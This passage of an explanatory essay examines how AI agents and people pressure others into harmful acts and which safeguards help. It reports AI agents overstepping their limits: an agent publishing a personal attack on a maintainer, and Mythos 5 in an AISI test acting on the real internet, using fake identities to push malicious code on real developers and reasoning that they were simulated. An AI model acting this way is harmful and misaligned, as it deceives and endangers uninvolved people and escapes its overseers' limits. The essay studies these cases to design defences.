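Nobody has been able to verify any of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. His best evidence is that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, too soon for a person to have done the research by hand. This is good evidence that software wrote the post, but the operator could still have prompted it with a one-line instruction. Stories like this also warrant some suspicion in general.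 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that a lot of human activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was passed off as impressive AI behaviour.

Shambaugh faced the same pressure whether or not someone prompted the agent to apply it. The distinction matters more for predicting how often this will happen, because agents that do it unprompted could cause trouble for people even when the agents' operators meant no harm.

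### The AI Security Institute's test

The second case involved code that was actually malicious. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into computer networks built for the purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

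In the worst run, Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data. After failing to do so within the test network, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

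The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. Another person who received a suspicious file opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering what had happened. But it wrote that the margin had been narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone either. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made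 the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

AISI couldn't establish whether the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI said its first analysis gave a mixed picture, and it was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real and to what extent it had believed they were part of a fictional test.

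### The October follow-ups

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs affected real people or organisations. According to Constantin, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the summary the model had written of its work just before it submitted the malicious code, and made as many as 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

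With about four edits, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it still attacked in every run even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

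The comparison with a person acting against their own judgement is shaky, because the model gave its answers in separate questioning, and in many of the attacking runs its written reasoning never mentioned harm. In July, the model had called the maintainers "personas" in that reasoning. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that they rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. If they are right, a maintainer can't count on stopping such an agent by telling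 it that she is real.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
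| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results it was getting were fabricated.

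As in the blackmail simulations, the targets were fictional, so these rates don't show how often a real maintainer would give in. The only evidence on that is the two real attempts, which both failed. Even if they were a random sample, two failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 78%. They aren't, because a maintainer who gives in may never tell anyone, and one who is fooled may never find out.

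### XZ Utils, where the pressure worked

An earlier campaign, apparently run by people, got much further. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it mostly alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list that changes were taking too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. One of the accounts offered sympathy, then suggested he hand the project over to someone else.

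Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the power to publish new versions. Two versions published in early 2024 contained a backdoor, which could have given outsiders control of a great many computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most organisations use.

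Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. The complaining accounts had almost no history elsewhere, so many people who studied the emails suspect that these accounts belonged to the same operation, but this is also unproven.

Collin may have been following his own judgement when he shared the work. He was overstretched, and a competent volunteer had been helping him for months, so it was a sensible decision given what he knew. The complaints made it harder to carry on alone. Nobody asked him to approve a backdoor, and once Jia Tan could publish new versions, the code could be released whether or not Collin would have approved of it.

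The campaign took more than two years, while the agent in AISI's test had only a few days and MJ Rathbun published its attack within hours of starting work. Making helpful contributions for two years takes a person a lot of work, but it could be easy for an AI agent. This is only an inference, because no known agent has tried it.

### Belief or the cost of refusing?

Some of the tactics in the three cases were meant to change what the maintainer believed, for example by making the code seem safe. Others made refusing more unpleasant, and a few could do both.

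| Case | Tactic | Mainly aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Argued that only the quality of the code should count | Belief |
| | Called the refusal prejudice, in public | Both |
| | Published a personal attack | Cost of refusing |
| AISI's test | Made malicious code look harmless | Belief |
| | Invented people who supported the request | Both |
| | Told the maintainer that a warning was unfair | Cost of refusing |
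| XZ Utils | Sent months of useful improvements | Belief |
| | Complained about delays | Cost of refusing |
| | Offered sympathy and suggested handing over | Both |

Invented supporters influence a maintainer in both ways, as real majorities do in conformity experiments. They seem to vouch for the code, and refusing it would seem to disappoint all of them. A maintainer who reads the code carefully can judge it without relying on these false endorsements, but still has to say no to everyone who seems to be waiting.

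This makes the failure in AISI's test less informative about pressure than it looks. The agent failed mainly because it didn't deceive the maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious. Approving it after that would have meant knowingly sending malware to the project's users, and hardly anyone would do that to avoid an awkward conversation.

Shambaugh's case is a better test of pressure because the agent did not deceive him about the code. He thought he should refuse, and he did, even though the agent made refusing unpleasant. But he had a clear policy to point to, and he knew his accuser was software. The agent might have had more success with a tired maintainer working alone if the accusations had seemed to come from several of her users and she had thought the change was unwise but not against policy.

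## Safeguards that work on beliefs, and where they stop

In AISI's test, the maintainer recognised the agent's code as malicious and refused to approve it. Many safeguards against harmful influence are meant to produce this result. They keep false claims away from people or help people recognise that they are false, on the assumption that someone who can recognise a bad argument won't take a harmful action. The clerk is a counterexample, because she saw what was wrong with the payment and made it anyway.

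Some arithmetic shows how much such safeguards could achieve. Suppose a clerk notices 60% of improper payment requests, refuses half of the ones she notices, and pays all the rest. She stops 30% of them. If training gets her to notice 90%, she stops 45%, and even if she noticed every one she would stop only 50%. To do better, something has to change what she does after noticing. But if she always refuses what she recognises as improper, training alone could stop everything. (These figures are invented.)

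### Rules that keep models truthful

One safeguard applies to the AI itself. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. People rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

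When a standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. In the next experiment, with 818 people, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The instruction had little effect when the model argued against the theory: belief fell by 12.9 points without it and 11.0 with it. The two experiments recruited people separately, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing groups within a single randomised experiment, but the difference between 11.9 and 4.6 is unlikely to be due to chance.

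The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model argued for the theory but had only about two-thirds of its usual effect.

Belief still rose on average because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can pick out facts that sound suspicious and leave out the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A fact-checker checking each statement in the conversation might find nothing to correct.

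Developers can also train models to be this careful without being told. In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did as instructed and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results are better evidence of what developers can achieve than of how today's models behave.

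The last experiment also measured something closer to action. Its 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though for ethical reasons nobody published anything. The share of people who would probably post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after an AI argued for it. Even that rise could be due to chance. Yet the three models that followed instructions had changed beliefs by roughly similar amounts in both directions.

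So people came to believe things without becoming much more willing to say them in public. Arguing against a theory also made people less willing to share it, even when their belief in it hadn't fallen. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing things that may be false because it can damage their reputation. Worrying about what others think can push people into bad decisions, but if they're right, it also sometimes keeps people from acting on a bad belief.

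These results are good evidence that truthfulness rules help when people act because of what they believe. The rules also limit pressure, but only when the pressure depends on a lie.

| Source of pressure | What a truthfulness rule prevents | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Inventing an order from the finance director | Passing on a real order |
| Small steps | Denying that more requests will follow | Not mentioning them |
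| Embarrassment | Posing as "Tom in procurement" | Saying that a real colleague will be disappointed |
| Group pressure | Inventing supporters | Pointing out that three colleagues have already approved |
| Payment | Promising money that will never arrive | Paying a real bonus |
| Threats | Bluffing | Making a threat that the sender can and will carry out |

The middle column still covers a lot. If Mythos 5 had followed such a rule, it couldn't have used invented identities to pressure the maintainer. But the rule has to be in the model, and someone with enough control over the model can remove it. Costello and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and found no detectable difference between it and the standard version in how well they promoted conspiracy theories.

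### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

An AI label is supposed to put people on their guard. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems have had to make sure people in the EU know when they are interacting with one (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Labels seem to do little to stop AI from changing people's minds. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Over 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the label had no detectable effect on how much their views changed or whether they intended to share the message. In the experiments on matters of opinion described earlier, people who knew they were talking to an AI even argued back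 less and changed their minds more.

There is less evidence about what people do after seeing a label. In the e-book experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand had no clear effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. But that label disclosed the chatbot's commercial interest, and everybody already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

Labeling an AI as an AI may reduce people's embarrassment about refusing it more than it weakens the AI's arguments. In the study of moral dilemmas, people often said things they didn't privately think after hearing a group of humans, but almost never after hearing an AI. If the clerk learns that "Tom" is software, she may still find his reasons convincing, but she no longer has to worry about hurting his feelings. In the earlier model, the label lowers r but doesn't change d. Researchers could test this by sending people the same improper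 request with and without a label, then recording what they thought of it and what they did.

Disclosure can also backfire, as it did when human advisers revealed a conflict of interest and people followed their advice more. And some pressure doesn't depend on who or what the sender is. If the finance director really wants the payment made, knowing that the request came from an AI assistant doesn't help the clerk. A threat sent by software is also still real if the software can carry it out.

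Labels are also easy to leave off, and a fraudster who uses an AI to pose as Tom won't add one. To deal with part of this problem, EU law requires companies to build a machine-readable mark into the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Lewis Silkin gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market in August. But the clerk can't see the mark, so it would help her only if her email program checked for it and warned her.

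### Warning people about the techniques

Psychologists use the term "inoculation" for warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it. William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He exposed people to weak attacks on a belief, along with replies, so that they would resist stronger attacks later. Newer versions teach people to recognise general techniques, such as scapegoating or presenting only two options when there are more, so that the warning applies to more than one claim.

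In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported one of the largest tests. They ran short videos about manipulation techniques as adverts on YouTube, then asked viewers a question about a technique within a day. Viewers correctly identified the technique about 5 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video. In the team's online experiments, the videos also improved people's stated decisions about what to share.

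Recognition is the first step in the calculation above, so a 5-point gain is useful but small. It doesn't measure how many people would refuse a request after recognising the technique behind it. The videos also deal mostly with misleading arguments, and the clerk's manager hardly offered an argument.

A 1978 experiment suggests that people can also learn to resist social pressure. Arthur Beaman and colleagues gave some students a lecture on why people often fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Two weeks later, each student in the study came across a man who seemed to need help while someone working with the researchers ignored him. About 43% of those who had heard the lecture stopped to help, compared with 25% of those who hadn't.

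This study is closer to the clerk's situation because it measured a real action under pressure from someone else's behaviour. But the lecture may have worked by changing a belief. People often take a bystander's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and students who knew this may have realised sooner that the man needed help, rather than overcoming any reluctance to act.

A similar lesson for the clerk might explain that most people find it awkward to refuse a manager, and that fraudsters rely on this. She might then feel less rude about refusing, or take her own doubts more seriously. The lesson wouldn't help much if the manager threatened to end her contract, because she could still lose her salary by refusing.

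### A large trial of phishing training

Many employers train staff to recognise phishing, in which a fraudster sends a legitimate-looking message to get someone to click a link or give away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of this training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. The organisation sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

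The organisation had randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email immediately saw a training page. Depending on the group, the page was either plain or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. All staff had to take a separate security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

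The 1.7 points probably understate the effect of training on people who take it. People saw the training page only if they clicked, and roughly four in ten people in the training groups never did. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who had seen one without finishing it. But people chose whether to finish, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because completing the plain pages brought no such benefit.

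The researchers recorded only clicks, not what people thought of the emails, so the trial can't show whether people clicked because they didn't notice anything wrong or because they ignored their doubts. Either could explain the differences between emails. The vacation message may have looked more genuine than the others, or people may have wanted to read it enough to click despite their doubts.

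Most clicks probably happened because employees didn't notice the trick. The emails imitated routine office messages, and nobody pressured the employees to open them. Anyone who suspected a trick could delete the email without offending anyone. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the training was meant to increase the share of bad requests that people noticed, but it seems to have done so only slightly.

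Other studies that Ho and colleagues review suggest that people don't always use what they know. After training, people usually do better at picking out phishing emails in quizzes. But in one workplace experiment, trained employees did no better than those who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again. The employees may therefore have lacked attention more than knowledge. A nurse who could spot a phishing email in a quiz may not be looking for one while she clears her inbox before a shift.

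Like the clerk, the nurse fails to act on what she knows, but the clerk thinks "this is wrong" as she pays, while the nurse doesn't think "this is a trick" as she clicks. Researchers could look for people like the clerk by asking employees, just after they click, whether anything had bothered them. Some would misreport their doubts, either denying them to avoid looking reckless or claiming them to avoid looking foolish. Asking before they click would avoid this problem but put them on their guard.

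The trial is therefore strong evidence that this kind of training does little to stop people clicking, but it provides little evidence about pressure. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations spend their money instead on technical protections, such as login methods that phishing sites can't easily exploit.

### What the rules count as harm

Laws and company policies have to define harmful influence before anyone can act on it, and a definition that required a change of belief would not cover the clerk's case. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level of manipulative ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI had a similar category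 for persuasion from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave.

| Rule | What has to change | Does it cover pressure without deception? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Behaviour | Unclear |
| EU code | Beliefs or behaviour | Possibly, but it doesn't name threats or payment |
| Google's threshold | Beliefs and behaviour | Possibly, if beliefs change as well |
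| OpenAI's former category | Beliefs or actions | Not explicitly |
| Anthropic's constitution | Nothing, because it restricts the methods | Yes, it names threats against users |

**Article 5** bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. Nobody's beliefs have to change, so an AI that got the clerk to pay against her judgement could in principle fall under the ban.

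The ban applies only if the distortion comes from impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. If an AI truthfully tells the clerk that she will lose her contract unless she pays, she has more information than before. However, *Recital 29*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people notice but are "not able to control or resist", and a lawyer could argue that this describes relentless pressure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans, partly because the fines are so high (up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover). An honest threat therefore probably falls outside this ban, although a court might disagree.

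Article 5 separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation. That might cover an agent that offers dangerous work to people who badly need money. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. Threats that Article 5 doesn't cover can still be illegal under other laws. Blackmail, for example, is a crime whether or not the blackmailer uses an AI to write the message.

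CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the EU code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" and mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as the means. Because of the "or", this covers cases where only behaviour changes. But the code counts only attempts aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make high-stakes decisions, and that limit may matter more. One clerk is not a large number of people, and £40,000 probably isn't enough to make her a high-stakes decision-maker. A lone maintainer whose software runs on millions of computers is more likely to count as one.

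A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result. Read literally, this excludes a model that gets many people to do harmful things they still think are wrong. Google may not have intended that. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. But Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the same pairing of beliefs and behavior from the previous year's framework, so the wording isn't a slip in one version. Google DeepMind's experiment measured beliefs and actions separately, so its researchers could test models against a threshold of "beliefs or behavior".

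The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach this threshold. Google reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, but doesn't say how. If the defences are labels and training, the evidence above gives little reason to rely on them.

OpenAI's original persuasion category covered attempts to change what people believe or do. At its highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, which still assumes that people act because they have come to believe something. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior and its limits on political uses. The behavior rules prohibit models from steering users through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts.

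In 2024, Anthropic decided not to include persuasion among the dangerous abilities in its safety policy because it thought nobody understood persuasion well enough yet. Under its constitution, though, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or threats. The constitution's general rules on honesty and manipulation also cover people who aren't users, such as the maintainer in AISI's test.

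Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in being manipulated from the harm in what a person then believes or does. Rules about methods have an advantage over rules about results because a company can check a model's messages for threats or false urgency before release, without knowing whether anyone would give in or what they would think as they did. But a model may not follow a written rule, as AISI's test of Anthropic's own Mythos 5 showed.

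## Controls on the action itself

A two-day hold on first payments to new suppliers works whether the clerk making the payment believes the supplier is legitimate, is giving in to her manager, or hasn't thought about it.

Controls like this one work only if she can't remove them herself. If she can waive the two days by ticking a box, her manager will ask her to tick it, and she will have one more request to resist.

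| Control | What sets it off | What it counters best | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Any risky action | Authority, payment or threats aimed at one person | Each person sees too little to notice a problem |
| Two-person approval | A large payment or a new supplier | The same | Both people give in for the same reason |
| Check through a separate channel | New or changed account details | Impersonation | The requester controls both channels |
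| Limit | An amount or a running total | Small steps | Someone raises the limit |
| Delay | A first payment or a suspicion of fraud | Urgency and embarrassment | The pressure outlasts the delay |
| Reversal | Somebody noticing the problem | Any kind of pressure | The money has already moved on |
| Login key that stays on a device | Every login | Requests for a password or code | The person logs in and pays |

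### Two people instead of one

Separation of duties splits a risky action between people so that nobody can complete it alone, as in the earlier example of three colleagues who each handle one part of a payment. Two-person approval requires two people to agree to the same payment. Under either control, a manager who has bribed or frightened the clerk still needs the cooperation of someone else, who might report him. XZ Utils lost this protection once Jia Tan could both write code and publish it.

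The person who releases the money should see the whole file so that they can spot a problem. The main drawback is delay, because payments wait when that person is on holiday. A very small company or a project with one maintainer may not have a second person to do this.

How much the second approver helps depends on how often the two give in together. Suppose each complies with an improper request with probability p, and their compliance has correlation c. A correlation of 0 means that one person's compliance tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always do the same thing. The probability that both comply is

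p² + c × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the probability if they are independent. The second adds the extra cases in which they give in together. The table uses p = 0.2.

| Correlation (c) | Both comply | Second complies if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If one approver working alone would let through 20% of improper requests, a second, equally accurate approver would stop 80% of those if the two approvers' errors were independent, but only 40% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

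Two approvers' decisions can be correlated even if the approvers never speak to each other. If both receive the same forged invoice, whatever convinces one will probably convince the other. Sharing a manager has a similar effect. Suppose the manager presses both of them hard over 40% of improper payments, and each independently gives in half the time under that pressure but never without it. Each complies with 20% of the requests overall, as before, but both comply with 10% of them, a correlation of about 0.38.

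When two approvers relax because they rely on each other's checks, each is more likely to comply with an improper request (p), and their decisions become more correlated (c). If p rises to 0.4 and c is 0.5, both comply with 28% of improper requests, compared with 20% for one careful approver.

To address these causes, the second approver can report to a different manager, work from the original documents, and decide before seeing the first approver's decision. The requester shouldn't be able to choose the second approver. If any of five colleagues can give the second approval, and each independently has a 20% chance of complying, a requester who asks them one after another has a 67% chance of finding one who will. One refusal therefore has to stop the payment until someone more senior has reviewed it.

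Some joint bank accounts already require every holder to agree to a payment. Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, a speech to Singapore's parliament by a home affairs minister, distinguished these from accounts that let any holder pay alone. The ministry considered accounts that require agreement less likely to lose money to scams, which is a plausible judgement but not a measured result. The requirement would not stop a payment if every holder believed in the same fake investment.

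### Can an AI be the second approver?

An AI has no salary to lose and no reason to avoid an awkward conversation with the manager. It can also read the hundredth request of the day as closely as the first. Its reasons for approving a bad payment should therefore overlap less with the clerk's, which would keep c low.

Like people, models yield to social pressure. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that social pressure raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

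Even a mediocre AI approver could be useful if its mistakes were independent of the clerk's. Suppose it lets through half of all improper payments, while the clerk and her human colleague each let through 20%, and the two humans' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

| Who has to approve | Improper payments that get through |
|---|---|
| Clerk and colleague | 12% |
| Clerk and AI | 10% |
| Clerk, colleague and AI | 6% |

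In this invented example, the AI makes a slightly better second approver than the colleague, although it is much easier to fool. The best option is to keep both people and let the AI block a payment but not release one on its own. If someone fools the AI, the company still has the protection it had before.

That advantage could disappear in several ways. The two people may relax because the AI is checking, as some managers seemed to when they thought an AI colleague had written their documents. A fraudster can also try thousands of wordings on his own copy of a widely available model, whereas he gets only a few attempts at a human approver before she reports him. A wording that works may then work at every company using that model. Two copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a company gains little by adding a second copy as an approver.

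Singapore has given AI the power to block online scam content. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told parliament that programs would be able to issue orders against content they had identified as a scam with high confidence. People assess the less certain cases, and the head of the agency is responsible for what the program does. A program that approves payments could work similarly, blocking the obvious cases and passing the doubtful ones to a person. Someone would have to review its refusals, because failing to pay a genuine supplier also causes harm.

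### Checking through a separate channel

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a channel that the requester didn't choose. A new supplier or a change of bank details usually triggers it. If a known supplier appears to have emailed new bank details, for example, the clerk calls the supplier to check, using the phone number in an old contract instead of the one in the email. This works against an AI that poses as "Tom in procurement" or falsely claims to speak for the finance director, however well it writes, because the clerk doesn't have to judge from the message whether the request is real.

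Companies lose a lot of money when they check too late. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that losses from business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a supplier or a senior colleague, nearly tripled from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. In a common version, the fraudster poses as a known supplier and announces new bank details. Victims find out when they contact the real supplier or it complains that they haven't paid.

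The call takes a few minutes and may irritate the person called. Making it can still be hard, because a manager may take it as an accusation. A clerk who has already given in to him will skip the call if it is optional. To work in that case, the call has to be a condition of payment, with software that releases no money until someone other than the clerk has made the call and recorded the answer.

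Fraudsters can also fake the second channel. Most Singaporean victims of scams involving fake officials first hear from someone claiming to represent a bank, another financial firm or a phone company. The caller then transfers them to a supposed government officer, who accuses them of money laundering. Two organisations appear to confirm the same story, but the victim reached the second one through the first. Hanging up and calling the government's published number would let the victim reach the government independently of the first caller.

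If the manager really did send the message, calling him won't help, because he will confirm it. The check then has to go to someone he doesn't control, such as the finance director or the company's auditors.

### Limits, delays and reversals

A limit on each payment does little to stop a series of small increases. In the earlier example of payments that grow by 40% each time, a limit of £50,000 per payment would never stop the clerk. A limit of £5,000 on the total for any new supplier would block the fifth payment, after she had sent £3,552. This limit would also delay payments to some honest suppliers, so a company needs a way to raise it.

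The manager can then ask for a higher limit. Singapore's main retail banks make customers wait before an increase takes effect, and since October 2025 they have also blocked or held transfers that would take most of the money out of a large account.

People can set limits for themselves before any pressure starts. Money Lock, a service from Singapore's banks, lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. By the end of June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked up almost S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 each. The service mainly protects against someone breaking into an account, and a customer who wants to pay a fraudster may still find another way to reach the money. But that takes extra effort and gives her more time to reconsider.

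A delay can work for the same reason. It helps most when the pressure depends on a deadline or somebody waiting for an answer. In the lottery experiments, some choosers switched to the better lottery when they could choose again after the adviser had left. A two-day hold would give the clerk a similar second chance, provided she could cancel the payment without facing her manager again.

Delaying a payment would help more if someone else heard about it in the meantime. Singapore's state pension fund now lets members name up to two people who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. A delay mostly holds up honest payments, some of which are urgent. It also does little for a clerk whose manager threatens to end her contract, since the manager can repeat the threat the next day.

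A payment can be reversed only after somebody notices the problem, but reversal works whatever the reason for the payment, even if the clerk approved it without reading it. However, honest suppliers can't be sure the money is theirs until the reversal period has passed, and dishonest customers can claim they were tricked.

Speed also matters, because fraudsters move money on quickly. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million of scam proceeds, while victims lost S$410.6 million. The ordinary money frozen equalled about 26% of the ordinary money lost. For cryptocurrency, whose transactions nobody can reverse, the share was about 12%. These shares are approximate because some of the frozen money may come from earlier scams. The police also may not have returned all of it to victims.

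### Login keys that nobody can read out

A fraudster can ask for a password or one-time code over the phone, and a frightened person may give it to him even though she knows she shouldn't. Some newer login methods don't rely on a password or code that she could tell him.

In July 2026, Singapore introduced one of these, called a passkey, for Singpass, its national login system. The user's phone creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with Singpass. When she logs in, she unlocks the private key with her fingerprint, her face or a passcode, and Singpass uses the public key to verify it. The private key never leaves the phone and works only on the real Singpass site, so she can't type it into a fake page or read it out to a caller, even if he has persuaded or frightened her into wanting to.

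Passkeys protect an account only if a fraudster can't ask the user for a weaker way to log in. Singpass still accepts codes sent by text message, among other methods, so that people who can't use a passkey can still log in, but this lets a fraudster ask for a text code instead. A user could turn off the weaker methods for her own account if the system let her, but she would then need another way to get back in after losing her phone.

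A passkey also can't stop her from giving someone the phone and its passcode. Some victims in Singapore have handed over bank cards and revealed their PINs. More often, the fraudster needs no access to the account. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, and a passkey would only confirm that the right person was paying.

### When victims insist on paying

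Some of these victims keep paying after several people have told them to stop. Sun described a 64-year-old woman whose online partner said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her when his project finished. Over about two years, she sent him roughly S$400,000 for equipment and wages. Her family and the police tried to convince her that he was a fraudster, but she kept paying for some time. Neither the police nor the banks had the legal power to stop her at that point.

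She believed in the man and wanted to help him, so she wasn't acting against her judgement. People who pay a fake official may be more like the clerk, if they doubt the story but are too frightened to refuse. A control on the payment can stop it in either case, although the laws below were written mainly for people who have been deceived.

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have had more time to investigate suspicious payments. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank can delay a payment by up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank needs facts to support its suspicion, and an unusual payment isn't enough by itself. It must also cover any interest or charges the customer incurs directly because of the delay.

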